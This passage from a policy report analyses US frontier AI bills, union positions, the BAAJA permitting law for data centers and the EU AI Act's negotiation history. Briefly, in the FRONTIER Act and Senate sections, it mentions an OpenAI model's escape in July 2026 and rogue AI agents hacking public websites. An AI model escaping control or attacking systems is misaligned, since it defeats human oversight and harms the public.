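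Safety groups were more divided about the draft's contents but also opposed the preemption clause. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake", and the group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the attention to catastrophic risk and the independent verifiers but still wanted states to lead. The Institute for Law & AI judged the draft the best federal attempt so far but advised against passing it as written. It suggested that narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would make the draft an excellent first step.

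The draft's other opponents included NetChoice, a technology trade group, which complained that the audits endangered trade secrets, and Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, who called preemption a "non-starter".

### What changed in the FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, in July, the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a revised version of the draft's provisions on the Commerce Department.

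| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Main duties above $500 million in revenue | Basic duties with no revenue minimum; heavier duties for richer developers |
| Outside checks | Audits and a licensed verifier for every large developer | Annual audits for large developers; licensed verifiers for the very largest |
| Emergency powers | Court injunctions | Commerce may also halt a model, for 90 days at a time |
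| State laws overridden | Laws that specifically regulate model development | New state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
| End of preemption | After three years | No end date |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation | No channel for reporting violations |
| Jobs | Research hub and studies | None |

The new tiers closed a loophole in the June draft. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that under that draft, a company with billions from investors but no revenue could have trained a frontier model without having any obligations. The commentary estimates that about five companies fall into the top tier. The revision also made the preemption clause permanent, though it now covered fewer subjects.

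Several safety organizations became more supportive of the bill. In *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", and Nathan Calvin of Encode described it as meaningfully better than the draft. According to Capitol Releases, an archive of congressional press releases, the consumer group Public Knowledge opposed the draft but endorsed the revision. Trahan's list of supporters includes no unions, but the AFT's "Hard no" was about the June draft, so it does not count as opposition to the July bill.

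In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson objected that preemption would begin immediately, while the market for outside verifiers would take years to develop. State rules could therefore end before their federal replacements worked. Carson also criticized the bill for letting developers make the first decision on whether a dangerous model was worth releasing. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supported the bill overall, proposed keeping the state laws until the federal system is ready.

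Safety groups therefore became less committed to the alliance, even though the bill mainly targets state laws they had won. They were getting a federal version of those laws in exchange. Unions kept most of their state laws under the narrower preemption clause but gained nothing, and the draft's modest jobs provisions were gone.

### The Senate talks and Anthropic's draft

In the Senate, a bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal avoided the dispute by creating a federal program to evaluate advanced AI systems without preempting state law. The program would cover damage to labor markets as well as loss of control, which makes the bill one of the few on frontier AI to treat lost jobs as a harm to be measured. In September 2026 the two senators cited swarms of rogue AI agents that had hacked public websites, and told their leaders that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," as Solender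 reported.

Other senators were negotiating a broader bill that month, with a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models. It would override state AI laws, according to Stan. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that Cantwell had publicly raised concerns and that senators disagreed over how far to go.

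Republican leaders were a larger obstacle. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act before the midterm elections, and Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a "HOAX". In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) predicted no action before the elections, except possibly a weak measure on electricity costs.

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded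 was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. Anthropic, which had funded opposition to a freeze on state laws, was thus willing to preempt some of them if federal rules replaced them.

### Where the bills stood in early December 2026

| Proposal | Frontier provisions | Worker provisions | Preemption | Supporters | Opponents or critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | None | None | Most state AI laws, for ten years; later five, with exemptions | Cruz, House Republican leaders | Unions, music industry, safety groups, state officials |
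| Great American AI Act (draft) | Safety plans, incident reports, audits, whistleblower protection | Research hub, studies | Laws on model development, for three years | Obernolte, Trahan and four other House members | AFL-CIO, AFT, ARI, NetChoice |
| FRONTIER Act | Safety plans, incident reports, audits, power to halt | None | State duties on catastrophic risk, permanently | Same six members, Encode, Public Knowledge | ARI, unless amended |
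| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Federal evaluation program | Study of labor-market harm | None | Hawley, Blumenthal | Johnson and Trump (new federal rules in general) |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Duty of care, power to block models | None reported | State AI laws | Senators from both parties | Cantwell, over some terms |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluation, court-ordered blocks | None reported | Some state laws | Anthropic | Safety advocates |
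| Make AI Work for Americans Act | None reported | Industry-paid fund, training, unemployment benefits | None reported | Kelly, AFT, Teamsters | — |
| Hawley–Warner bill | None | Reports on AI-related layoffs | None | Hawley, Warner | — |

None of these proposals had become law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee when LegiScan recorded its status. Congress did pass a permitting law in December, but it matters mainly to the unions whose members build data centers.

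Bills that Congress has not passed expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. New proposals are already appearing, including one announced on 19 November in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, had privately proposed a bipartisan committee on AI if his party won the House, which it did. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects differing state laws to continue but thinks the new majority could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

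### Did opposing preemption delay frontier rules or protect them?

There is a case that unions helped delay strong frontier rules by rejecting the June draft, though they did not weaken its provisions. The draft contained an audit requirement, licensed verifiers and a $100 million testing agency. California has no audit requirement, and no state has licensed verifiers or a comparable agency. Unions rejected the draft over its preemption clause, even though the clause exempted most of their own laws, and this made the draft more awkward for Democrats to support. If unions had offered to back it in return for a better clause, a bipartisan bill might have moved before the OpenAI model's escape in July, or soon after it.

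On the opposite reading, opposition strengthened the federal provisions and helped the state ones survive. Among the state laws already in force, SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind the same large companies that a federal law would cover, and Illinois requires an audit. Replacing these laws with federal duties that need years of preparation could leave the public with less protection in the meantime. After the criticism, the sponsors also narrowed preemption and added an emergency power, which they might not have done if everyone had welcomed the draft.

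Both readings overstate the unions' role in 2026. Johnson controlled the House floor, Trump could veto any bill, and conservatives such as Roy opposed preemption for their own reasons. Any of these could have stopped the June draft without help from labor. The FRONTIER Act had more support from safety groups and no recorded union campaign against it, yet it got no further. The comparison is imperfect because Congress was in recess for much of the autumn, but it suggests that union opposition did not stall the frontier provisions.

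The evidence that unions improved the text is also thin. Labor's "Hard no" didn't give sponsors a specific clause to change in return for support. Safety and consumer groups made specific requests, and several became more supportive of the bill when the sponsors met some of those requests. Labor's opposition may still have given these groups more bargaining power, since a sponsor who expects to lose union-friendly Democrats needs other supporters more. Testing this would require the sponsors' correspondence or interviews with their staff. The switch from temporary to permanent preemption also complicates any claim that pressure simply improved the bill for the states.

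The 2025 result is clearer. The coalition stopped a moratorium that would have blocked future state frontier laws and put nothing in their place, so no safety provision was lost. Unions contributed, but governors and Tennessee's music industry probably had more influence on the Republicans whose votes were in doubt.

Unions may have more power over the outcome from January. Democratic leaders will then decide which bills get a vote, and they depend on labor much more than Johnson does, so a union objection that changed little in 2026 could stop a bill in 2027. It is unclear whether unions would accept preemption if it were limited to state frontier laws, or only once the federal replacements are working. Their April demand for a federal floor goes further than either condition, because it would let every state add stricter duties. That would deny developers a single set of rules, the main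 thing they want from a federal law.

### Money for workers on a separate track

Other bills address job losses but not frontier models. In November 2025 Hawley and Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced a bill that would require large companies and federal agencies to report layoffs caused by AI to the Labor Department. Like SB 951, California's law on AI and mass layoffs, the bill would help mostly by providing information.

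In September 2026, Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, proposed the Make AI Work for Americans Act, which would create an industry-funded AI Horizon Fund to pay for job training, apprenticeships, national service jobs and better unemployment benefits. The Office of Sen. Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) includes praise from the Teamsters' president, a local food workers' union and Weingarten, who called the funding a "Big Tech tax". At the AFL-CIO's convention that June, leaders of its 65 unions had complained that both parties were doing too little to protect workers from AI, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). Kelly's bill addresses that complaint far more fully than the studies in the June draft did.

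These bills don't compete directly with frontier bills for the most part, because taxes, training and unemployment benefits mostly belong to different committees from the ones that handle AI developers. One member can also work on both kinds of bill, as Hawley did by sponsoring a layoff bill and an evaluation bill. Neither kind became law, so neither displaced the other. They are more likely to compete for floor time and political credit, which party leaders ration. A Democratic majority that passed Kelly's fund could tell voters that it had dealt with AI, and some members might then feel less pressure to fight developers over audits.

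The two tracks could also help each other. Kelly's bill would give unions something worth bargaining for, which the June draft didn't. If sponsors added a fund like Kelly's to the FRONTIER Act, unions might accept narrow preemption, and safety groups would gain an ally with members in every congressional district. But the same developers would then face both a tax and an audit, so they would have more reason to oppose the bill. Nobody had put that package before Congress by early December, so no vote or amendment shows whether unions would accept it.

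## Unions that gain from building data centers

Construction unions want more data centers, the large computing sites where developers train and run AI models. Their members do the wiring and plumbing, so a slowdown in AI investment would leave them with less work. In late 2026, these unions backed a federal law meant to speed up construction of the power lines and power plants that data centers need, while several other unions opposed it.

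### What the building trades gain

Data centers have kept construction workers employed in a poor market. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, reports that private nonresidential construction spending outside data centers was nearly 8 percent lower in June 2026 than a year earlier. Data-center construction spending reached a record $6.5 billion in July and accounted for all the growth in nonresidential construction. The two-year total passed $133 billion.

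Construction pays well by the hour, but the work comes and goes, so members value a long run of projects. In northern Virginia, Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) has gained many hours of work and taken on hundreds of new apprentices. An electrician's apprenticeship usually lasts four or five years, so the local has a stake in projects that have not started yet.

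North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 construction unions, announced a partnership with OpenAI in March 2026 to train construction workers. In April it announced a labor agreement for a data-center campus in Michigan that is part of Stargate, a project of OpenAI and the cloud company Oracle. Mills Rodrigo writes that technology companies give contracts to union labor, and in return the unions fight rules that would slow construction.

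### What the permitting law changes

Republican senators Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee and Democratic senators Martin Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse released the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) on 30 September 2026. The nearly 500-page bill covers pipelines, mines and public transit as well as electricity. *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026) acknowledges that the text is not mainly about data centers but calls it "very much a data center bill", because power is the biggest obstacle to new AI sites.

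The shortage of power is severe. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that new grid connections in crowded areas commonly take four to seven years (cited in Gibbs, 2026, *Map shows where permitting bill could spur new data centers*). Pennsylvania had 1.5 gigawatts of data centers operating in September and another 32.2 gigawatts proposed.

Most of the first five rows below come from *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), the Institute for Progress think tank's guide to the bill as introduced. News reports on the later text supply the rest.

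| Subject | Main change |
|---|---|
| Environmental review | Narrower, faster reviews; a legal guarantee of public comment; limits on lawsuits |
| Water permits | Firmer status for general permits that cover many similar projects; limits on lawsuits |
| Historic preservation | Consultation required by law, but more discretion for federal agencies and less review by courts |
| Endangered species | A definition of the best available science; states may take over some federal consultation duties |
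| Permits already granted | Harder for a later administration to revoke |
| Power lines | More federal authority over lines that cross state borders; coordinated regional planning |
| Data centers | Higher charges for using and upgrading the grid; technical advice for local governments |

The limits on lawsuits may matter as much as the faster reviews. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, a federal agency must study a project's effects before approving it, and opponents can challenge the study in court. The new law cuts the time to sue over an energy project from five years to 150 days, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026). A bank that lends for a power plant therefore has less reason to fear that a judge will stop construction halfway through.

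The law could shorten permitting the most for power lines. Evergreen Action's *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026), from a climate group that supported the bill, says that a high-voltage line could take up to 17 years to permit, partly because every state on the route had to approve it, while a gas pipeline took less than three. Many data-center developers have therefore planned their own gas plants, with a combined capacity of about 90 gigawatts. Evergreen expects better transmission to bring them back to the grid and to cleaner power. Opponents answer that the law speeds up pipelines and gas plants too.

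### Who pays for the grid

BAAJA also requires utilities to charge data centers more for transmission and use the extra money to lower other customers' charges. Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA*, estimate that utilities could collect $55 billion this way, $35 billion more than under current policy. Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, reports that Heinrich's office says the estimate covers ten years.

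A charge of that size is unlikely to stop many projects. It averages $5.5 billion a year, while developers have recently spent about $66 billion a year on construction, not counting computers. Other customers would also benefit only modestly. If all $35 billion went to the country's roughly 130 million households, each would save about $27 a year.

Congress may already be reducing the charge. Johnson (2026), in *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole*, reports that the Senate passed a follow-up bill without a recorded vote on 3 December, the day the president signed BAAJA. The bill would exempt data centers that mainly provide internet access, telecommunications or related services. The environmental law group Earthjustice calls the effect uncertain but warns that the exemption could reach cloud computing and services such as ChatGPT and Claude. If it does, some of the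 companies that frontier laws cover would escape much of the charge. House leaders planned a vote for the following week, under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority.

### Does the law override states and towns?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues in its *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) that the act preempts the few means state, local and tribal authorities have to hold those companies to account. This claim is partly right but too broad.

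The best support for this comes from the law's transmission provisions. EconoTimes' *Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act Into Law* (2026) reports that the law expands federal authority over interstate power lines, so states will find it harder to block a line that would serve a data center elsewhere. Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat who voted no, said the changes to historic preservation law threatened tribal sovereignty and that tribes across the country did not support them. The law also removes most of the time that residents and local governments had to sue.

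States seem to keep much of their authority over electricity prices. Goggin and colleagues describe a "Ratepayer Protection Floor", a set of further safeguards that states could choose to adopt. But a separate bill from Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, would give federal regulators sole authority to set retail rates for data centers above 50 megawatts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NARUC's Tony Clark Guards State Rate Authority* (2026). The state regulators' association has asked the federal regulator to leave retail rates to the states.

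The most important local power is the power to refuse a data center. AI Now's key points cite no clause that would void a town's zoning decision or temporary ban on data centers, so that part of its claim remains unproven. BAAJA's technical advice program also suggests that towns would keep this power, since Evergreen describes it as help for communities weighing proposals "before they say yes". The 2025 House clause against state AI laws was closer to an explicit override, since it also covered local limits on data centers, according to Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability*.

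### The votes and the two coalitions

BAAJA moved through Congress quickly. Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, complained in KIRO 7's *New legislation would allow data centers on public land* (2026) that senators had held no hearings or markup. On 18 November, Oregon's two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Jeff Merkley, delayed a key vote to try to keep data centers off public land, according to Groetzinger's *BAAJA backers admit permitting bill will speed data center construction* (2026). The Senate passed the bill the next day by 62 to 33, the House followed on 1 December by 249 to 176, and President Trump signed it on 3 December.

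McIntosh (2026), in *Lame duck Congress passes permitting reform*, lists the unions on each side. The other entries come mostly from Blum and Edwards.

| Group | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Unions | Building trades coalition, AFL-CIO, IBEW, Iron Workers, Laborers, Plumbers and Pipefitters, Teamsters and others | National Education Association, a dockworkers' union, Association of Flight Attendants |
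| Energy and business | American Clean Power Association, Electric Power Supply Association, Business Roundtable | — |
| Environmental groups | Evergreen Action | Sierra Club, National Wildlife Federation, Earthjustice |
| Technology accountability | — | AI Now Institute |

Tribal opposition centered on the preservation changes, and no single organization spoke for all tribes.

The bill needed Democratic votes to pass both chambers, though most Democrats voted no. If the 46 House Democrats who supported it had opposed it, it would have lost by 222 to 203. In the Senate, 14 Democrats voted yes by McIntosh's count and 15 by Edwards's, and without them the bill would have fallen well short of the 60 votes needed to end debate. So labor's endorsement could have mattered more here than in the California votes on frontier safety, where the margins were wide. But clean-energy companies were pressing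 the same Democrats, and some of those Democrats wanted to show voters lower power bills. Comparing Democrats who have many construction workers in their districts with otherwise similar colleagues would help separate these influences.

Opposition to the permitting bill is no better a guide to opinion on AI safety. Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) cites a leaked transcript in which opponents, within hours of the bill's release, planned to tie it to data centers in their public messages. Environmental groups already objected to faster pipeline approvals and weaker reviews, and data centers gave them something more popular to oppose.

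### Moratoria on construction

A data-center moratorium is a temporary ban on new sites. It is separate from the 2025 proposal for a moratorium on state AI laws. Public support for such bans has grown quickly. In Heatmap's polling, 71 percent of Americans would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42 percent a year earlier. Local campaigns have fought projects in hundreds of towns. In the November midterms, voters approved measures against data centers and elected candidates who champion moratoria.

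Construction unions have been among the leading opponents of data center moratoriums in the states and in Washington. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, attended the event where Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, unveiled a bill for a national moratorium, but she later said that her union did not support one.

Legislators and regulators have mostly preferred to charge data centers instead of banning them. By March 2026, utilities in 36 states had 77 special pricing schemes for very large customers in force or awaiting approval. Ohio's regulators approved one that makes new data centers above 25 megawatts pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. In September the House voted 417 to 3 to have states consider full-cost pricing for customers above 100 megawatts, but Senate Democrats blocked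 the bill.

A moratorium could slow the training of new models, but it isn't a frontier provision. It would apply to a data center whether its computers ran a frontier model or stored photographs, and a developer with enough computing power elsewhere could keep training models without a safety plan or an audit. Residents mostly object to electricity bills, water use and noise, and a developer could address all three without making its models safer. Unions that defeat a moratorium therefore remove something that might have slowed AI, but they don't weaken a frontier provision.

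### Divisions within organized labor

The disagreement became public in August 2026, when Don Slaiman, political coordinator of IBEW Local 26, argued in The New York Times that people who want streaming, online banking and chatbots should support data centers. Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, replied in The Guardian that labor should unite against building data centers because of the technology they make possible. Each position matches the interests of the union's members, since electricians earn wages building data centers and office workers may lose their jobs to the software that runs in them.

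Few unions belong to only one camp. The Teamsters sponsored California's law on dismissal by software and also endorsed BAAJA. A California council of the Iron Workers endorsed SB 53, and the national union backed BAAJA. The electricians' union signed labor's 2025 letter against a federal ban on state AI laws. These positions are compatible because an ironworker can want more data centers and also want the companies that use them to publish safety plans.

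The teachers' unions are divided differently. The National Education Association opposed BAAJA. AFT has a partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train schoolteachers to use AI. AFT could lose that partnership in a wider fight with the companies, though this risk evidently did not stop Weingarten from opposing preemption.

All this makes it hard for the AFL-CIO to take a position on data center growth. Mills Rodrigo cites its resolution on AI and work, *We Want Good Jobs Today and Tomorrow*, as a sign that its leaders are reluctant to side with the seven in ten Americans who oppose local data centers. Its member unions agree much more easily on limits to automated dismissal, which don't hurt construction workers. Safety groups that want the AFL-CIO's help are therefore more likely to get it for rules on AI models than for a pause in construction.

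### Faster construction and catastrophic risk

BAAJA affects how fast developers can build and who pays for the grid. It contains none of the seven frontier provisions, and it sets no rules on how developers test models or when they report incidents. The Institute for Progress lists 12 topics in the bill as introduced, from transmission to geothermal energy, and AI model safety is not among them.

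Building data centers faster could still affect catastrophic risk. Developers use computing power to train larger models and run more copies of existing ones, so extra capacity can bring dangerous abilities sooner. Faster permits do not make auditors, testing methods or laws ready any sooner. If those permits bring forward a dangerous model by a year, regulators have a year less to prepare.

The usual reply is that developers who cannot get power in the United States will build elsewhere, perhaps in a country with weaker oversight. American courts and regulators have jurisdiction over a data center in Pennsylvania, and the government can more easily enforce an order to shut down a model if the computers are in the country. American law may also better protect a model's weights from theft.

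The reply is strongest when new American capacity replaces foreign capacity instead of adding to it. In a hypothetical case, BAAJA leads to 10 extra gigawatts of data centers in the United States, 4 of which companies would otherwise have built abroad. The world total still rises by 6, so overall risk falls only if the better oversight of the 4 that moved reduces risk by more than the 6 new gigawatts add.

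The difference in oversight may also be smaller than the reply assumes. SB 53's thresholds do not depend on where the computers are, so a Californian company would not fall below them by training its next model overseas. Having the computers in the United States would help most with the proposed federal power to halt a model, but that power is not yet law, so for now the advantage lies mainly in what the government could do later.

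BAAJA will probably take years to affect either side of this argument, because builders still have to plan, finance and construct the lines after an agency approves them. Developers who install their own gas plants don't have to wait for the grid, so the law may change where their power comes from more than how soon they get it.

The political effects could come sooner. Whitehouse described BAAJA as "a strong, bipartisan whack against an industry run amok", and Democrats who voted for it can tell voters that they made AI companies pay. That could make some of them less eager to work on an audit bill. This is not evidence that BAAJA crowded out the FRONTIER Act, which House leaders had already declined to advance before the elections.

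No construction union is known to have campaigned against requirements for safety plans, audits or incident reports. Construction unions would have more reason to oppose giving a government the power to halt models, especially if it used that power often enough to make investors cancel projects. A single halted release would matter much less to them, since the developer would still need the data center for its other models.

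## The European Union's AI Act and its 2026 amendment

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 combined rules for frontier models with occupational protections. European negotiators therefore had to settle both together, while California's legislators could pass safety and job bills in separate years. Authors, performers and publishers also told the negotiators that they wanted binding rules on AI models, so that they could find out whether developers had used their work. A 2026 amendment postponed most of the Act's workplace rules but did not change the duties on the most capable models.

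### How models entered the Act

The European Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI by use. It banned a few applications, put strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as hiring software, and left most others alone. It had no category for a model that people can use for almost anything. In late 2022 the Council of member governments proposed extending some of the high-risk rules to general-purpose systems and asked the Commission to work out the details later. This history comes from *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels.

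ChatGPT appeared at about the same time. In March 2023 Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating any system that writes complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a German conservative, objected that this would cover many harmless activities.

Parliament's text set separate duties for "foundation models", which developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. Members approved the text in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Every provider would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy before releasing a foundation model. The amendments in European Parliament (2023) also called for independent experts to help evaluate models. Makers of generative models would have had to publish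 a summary of the copyrighted material they used in training.

The largest US companies opposed both requirements. In documents that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained from the Swedish government, Microsoft asked negotiators to delete the references to independent experts and to exempt models that a company keeps off the market. Google called the copyright summary "unnecessary and difficult to implement", and Microsoft and Meta opposed it too. The US government suggested that experts need only be "sufficiently" independent.

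By October the negotiators were considering a top tier of "very capable foundation models", which independent auditors would check regularly. Microsoft wanted the Act to cover only the most capable models, and said so in a paper dated four days before the press first reported the idea of a top tier. But Google wanted the negotiators to reject the tier.

### The France-Germany-Italy paper

On 9 November 2023, officials from several governments spoke against any rules for foundation models at a Council working group. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). France, Germany and Italy then circulated a paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Developers would publish a "model card" describing how each model works, but would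 face no sanctions at first.

The French and German governments each had a national company to protect. Fortune (2023) reported that the software company SAP and the manufacturer Bosch had funded Germany's Aleph Alpha, and that Cédric O, a former French digital minister, led the lobbying for Mistral, which he had co-founded. The main French and German business federations, Medef and BDI, also backed the three governments, according to the Hermes Center's *Don't Spy EU*.

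These governments had leverage because they needed only one more member state to block the law in the Council. Four states with more than 35 percent of the EU's population can block a law, and France, Germany and Italy together have nearly half. On 21 November negotiators discussed a compromise that TIME described as a setback for Parliament, which wanted stricter rules for all foundation models. The three institutions reached a deal in December.

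| | Parliament, June 2023 | Idea under discussion, October 2023 | Three-country paper, November 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models with risk duties | All foundation models | Strictest duties for a top tier | None by law | Systemic-risk models |
| Independent checks | Experts help evaluate models | Regular outside audits for the top tier | None reported | Not required |
| Training data | Public summary of copyrighted material, for generative models | Proof of compliance with copyright law | None reported | Public summary of all training content, for all general-purpose models |
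| Sanctions | Fines | Not settled | None at first | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue |

The final Act has two tiers of rules for general-purpose models. Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish the training-data summary, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of *systemic-risk models* must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

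Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to make a provider restrict or withdraw a model. This gives the EU a legal power to halt a release. The US Congress was still debating such a power in December.

Independent checks were removed from the text between October and December, as the audit requirement later was from SB 53. Microsoft had asked for the independent experts to be deleted before the change, and its request was specific enough to check against the result, so it is decent evidence of influence. But the US government had pressed for the same change, and three large governments wanted to remove far more than the audits, so nobody can tell how much of the change Microsoft caused.

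### What the lobbying counts leave out

Corporate Europe Observatory counted 277 meetings about AI that members of the European Parliament reported between January and 12 October 2023. Companies and trade associations took part in 185 of them, and civil-society groups in about one in ten. Business had a larger share of the meetings with senior Commission officials, at 84 of 97, while civil society had 12 and academics had one. Another Corporate Europe Observatory report, quoted by PYMNTS, found that members of Parliament had at least 565 meetings with business interests about the Act.

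The technology industry's declared lobbying budget in Brussels rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023. It later reached €151 million, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. These figures cover lobbying on all digital issues, and companies report them themselves in the EU's Transparency Register.

The meeting counts are weaker evidence about the model rules than they seem. The researchers looked for AI in each meeting's title or related file, so they would have missed meetings with vague labels. They sorted lobbyists into five categories, none of them for unions. Their "trade association" category could include publishers and record companies, which opposed Google over training data.

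The biggest gap in a count of meetings at the Parliament and Commission is that it omits lobbying in national capitals. Mistral and Aleph Alpha won their main victory by persuading ministers in Paris and Berlin, and the count would include almost none of that lobbying.

### Did copyright help carry the safety duties?

Creative workers asked for binding rules for AI models before Parliament had voted on any. In April 2023, 43 guilds and unions signed the Authors' Rights Initiative's *Authors and Performers Call for Safeguards Around Generative AI* (2023). They shared AI experts' worry about losing control of generative AI and quoted OpenAI's list of GPT-4's risks, which included the spread of weapons and "risky emergent behaviors".

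The signers wanted developers to disclose their training data, prove their legal right to it and accept liability for what their models produce. They also wanted some of the computing to be done in Europe and model makers to be kept out of search and social media. They did not include tests for dangerous capabilities among their conditions for selling a model in Europe.

By September their letters had mostly stopped mentioning the wider risks. The European Composer and Songwriter Alliance's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Draft EU AI Act*, from organizations of authors, performers and other creative workers, asked for consent, payment, openness about training data and visible labels on AI output. Publishers, record companies and film producers made a similar case in GESAC's *AI Act and use of copyright-protected content in AI systems*, which asked developers to keep detailed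 records of the works they used. Many of those signatories employ or commission the workers represented in the first letter, and the two groups often disagree about pay, but both need to know which works a developer copied before they can charge for them.

The three governments' paper threatened the training-data summary along with the risk duties. In October, 70 French creative organizations had already written to Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne because France had expressed reservations about transparency duties, according to CEPIC's *Let's build a world-class AI that respects literary and artistic property rights* (2023). Netzwerk Autorenrechte's *European cultural communities call for human centric and culture-friendly AI regulation #AIACT* (2023), a 24 November letter from 15 authors' and translators' organizations, asked the leaders of all three countries to return to binding law. The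 organizations complained that the paper had no sanctions for safety incidents, but their examples were copyright violations, data misuse and poor labeling.

They kept lobbying after the December deal, when governments still had to approve the text. The Copyright Initiative's *Open letter to the Federal Government* (2024), from 44 German associations with more than 140,000 members, asked the German government to accept the draft without further cuts. EVA's *Joint statement from European creators and rightsholders in support of the adoption* (2024), from over two hundred organizations across Europe, made the same request of all member states on 1 February. It called the rules for AI models "light-touch obligations" and a minimum. The governments' ambassadors approved the Act unanimously the next day, and Parliament approved it in March by 523 votes to 46.

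The creators' lobbying is better evidence that job protection helps AI safety than the union endorsements in California. By supporting the training-data summary, creators also supported the law that contained the systemic-risk duties, and they lobbied the same governments that were trying to weaken that law. German ministers who heard from Aleph Alpha about compliance costs also heard from creators, who make up a far larger group of voters.

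The dates limit the claim, though. Parliament's negotiators had proposed tougher rules for these systems in March 2023, before the guilds' paper. The November compromise had already been proposed three days before the authors' letter to the three leaders. AI experts also pressed the German government, sending it a warning on 28 November (Verfassungsblog, 2023). And because the February vote was unanimous, it doesn't show how close any government came to voting no.

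Creators might also have diverted the negotiations toward copyright. Between June and December, the training-data duty expanded from generative models to all general-purpose models, and from copyrighted works to all training content, while the risk duties narrowed from all foundation models to the top tier. No creative organization is known to have offered one change in exchange for the other, and the companies that fought the risk duties also fought the copyright duty, although the timing is consistent with a trade.

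A more plausible drawback is that the copyright clause gave France another reason to resist the model rules, since French objections in October were partly about transparency. A costly job clause similarly brings employers into a fight over a frontier bill. On balance, the creators probably made binding rules somewhat more likely to survive, while having little influence on what the systemic-risk duties required.

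### What unions sought and got

Trade unions focused mainly on a different part of the Act, the rules for high-risk systems at work. Parliament's 2023 text would have required employers to consult workers' representatives before using such a system, "with a view to reaching an agreement". The final Act only requires employers to inform the representatives and the affected workers. *Recital 92* of the Act notes that any duty to consult under other European or national law still applies. This helps workers most in countries that already have strong consultation laws.

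Unions did better on national law. As Parliament had proposed, the final Act lets member states keep or adopt rules on AI at work that are more favorable to workers, and encourage collective agreements that go further. In April 2026, American unions asked Congress for the same arrangement.

The Act classifies software that helps employers hire, promote, dismiss, monitor or assign work to people as high-risk. The maker must manage the software's risks and design it so that a person can oversee it. This classification was already in the Commission's draft, so unions mainly had to defend it. Uber told the Commission that it was "problematic" to treat all AI systems used in employment this way. Negotiators then agreed to let makers decide that a listed system posed no significant risk. Over a hundred civil-society organizations objected, and Parliament's legal service criticized the idea. The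 Act also bans most emotion recognition at work, as California did in 2026.

Unions never considered this enough, because the Act is mostly a product-safety law and has few rules on how managers may use products that comply with it. They have campaigned for a separate law on *algorithmic management*, the use of software to direct and judge workers. A 2024 directive covers people who work through apps, such as delivery couriers, but most employees have no similar protection.

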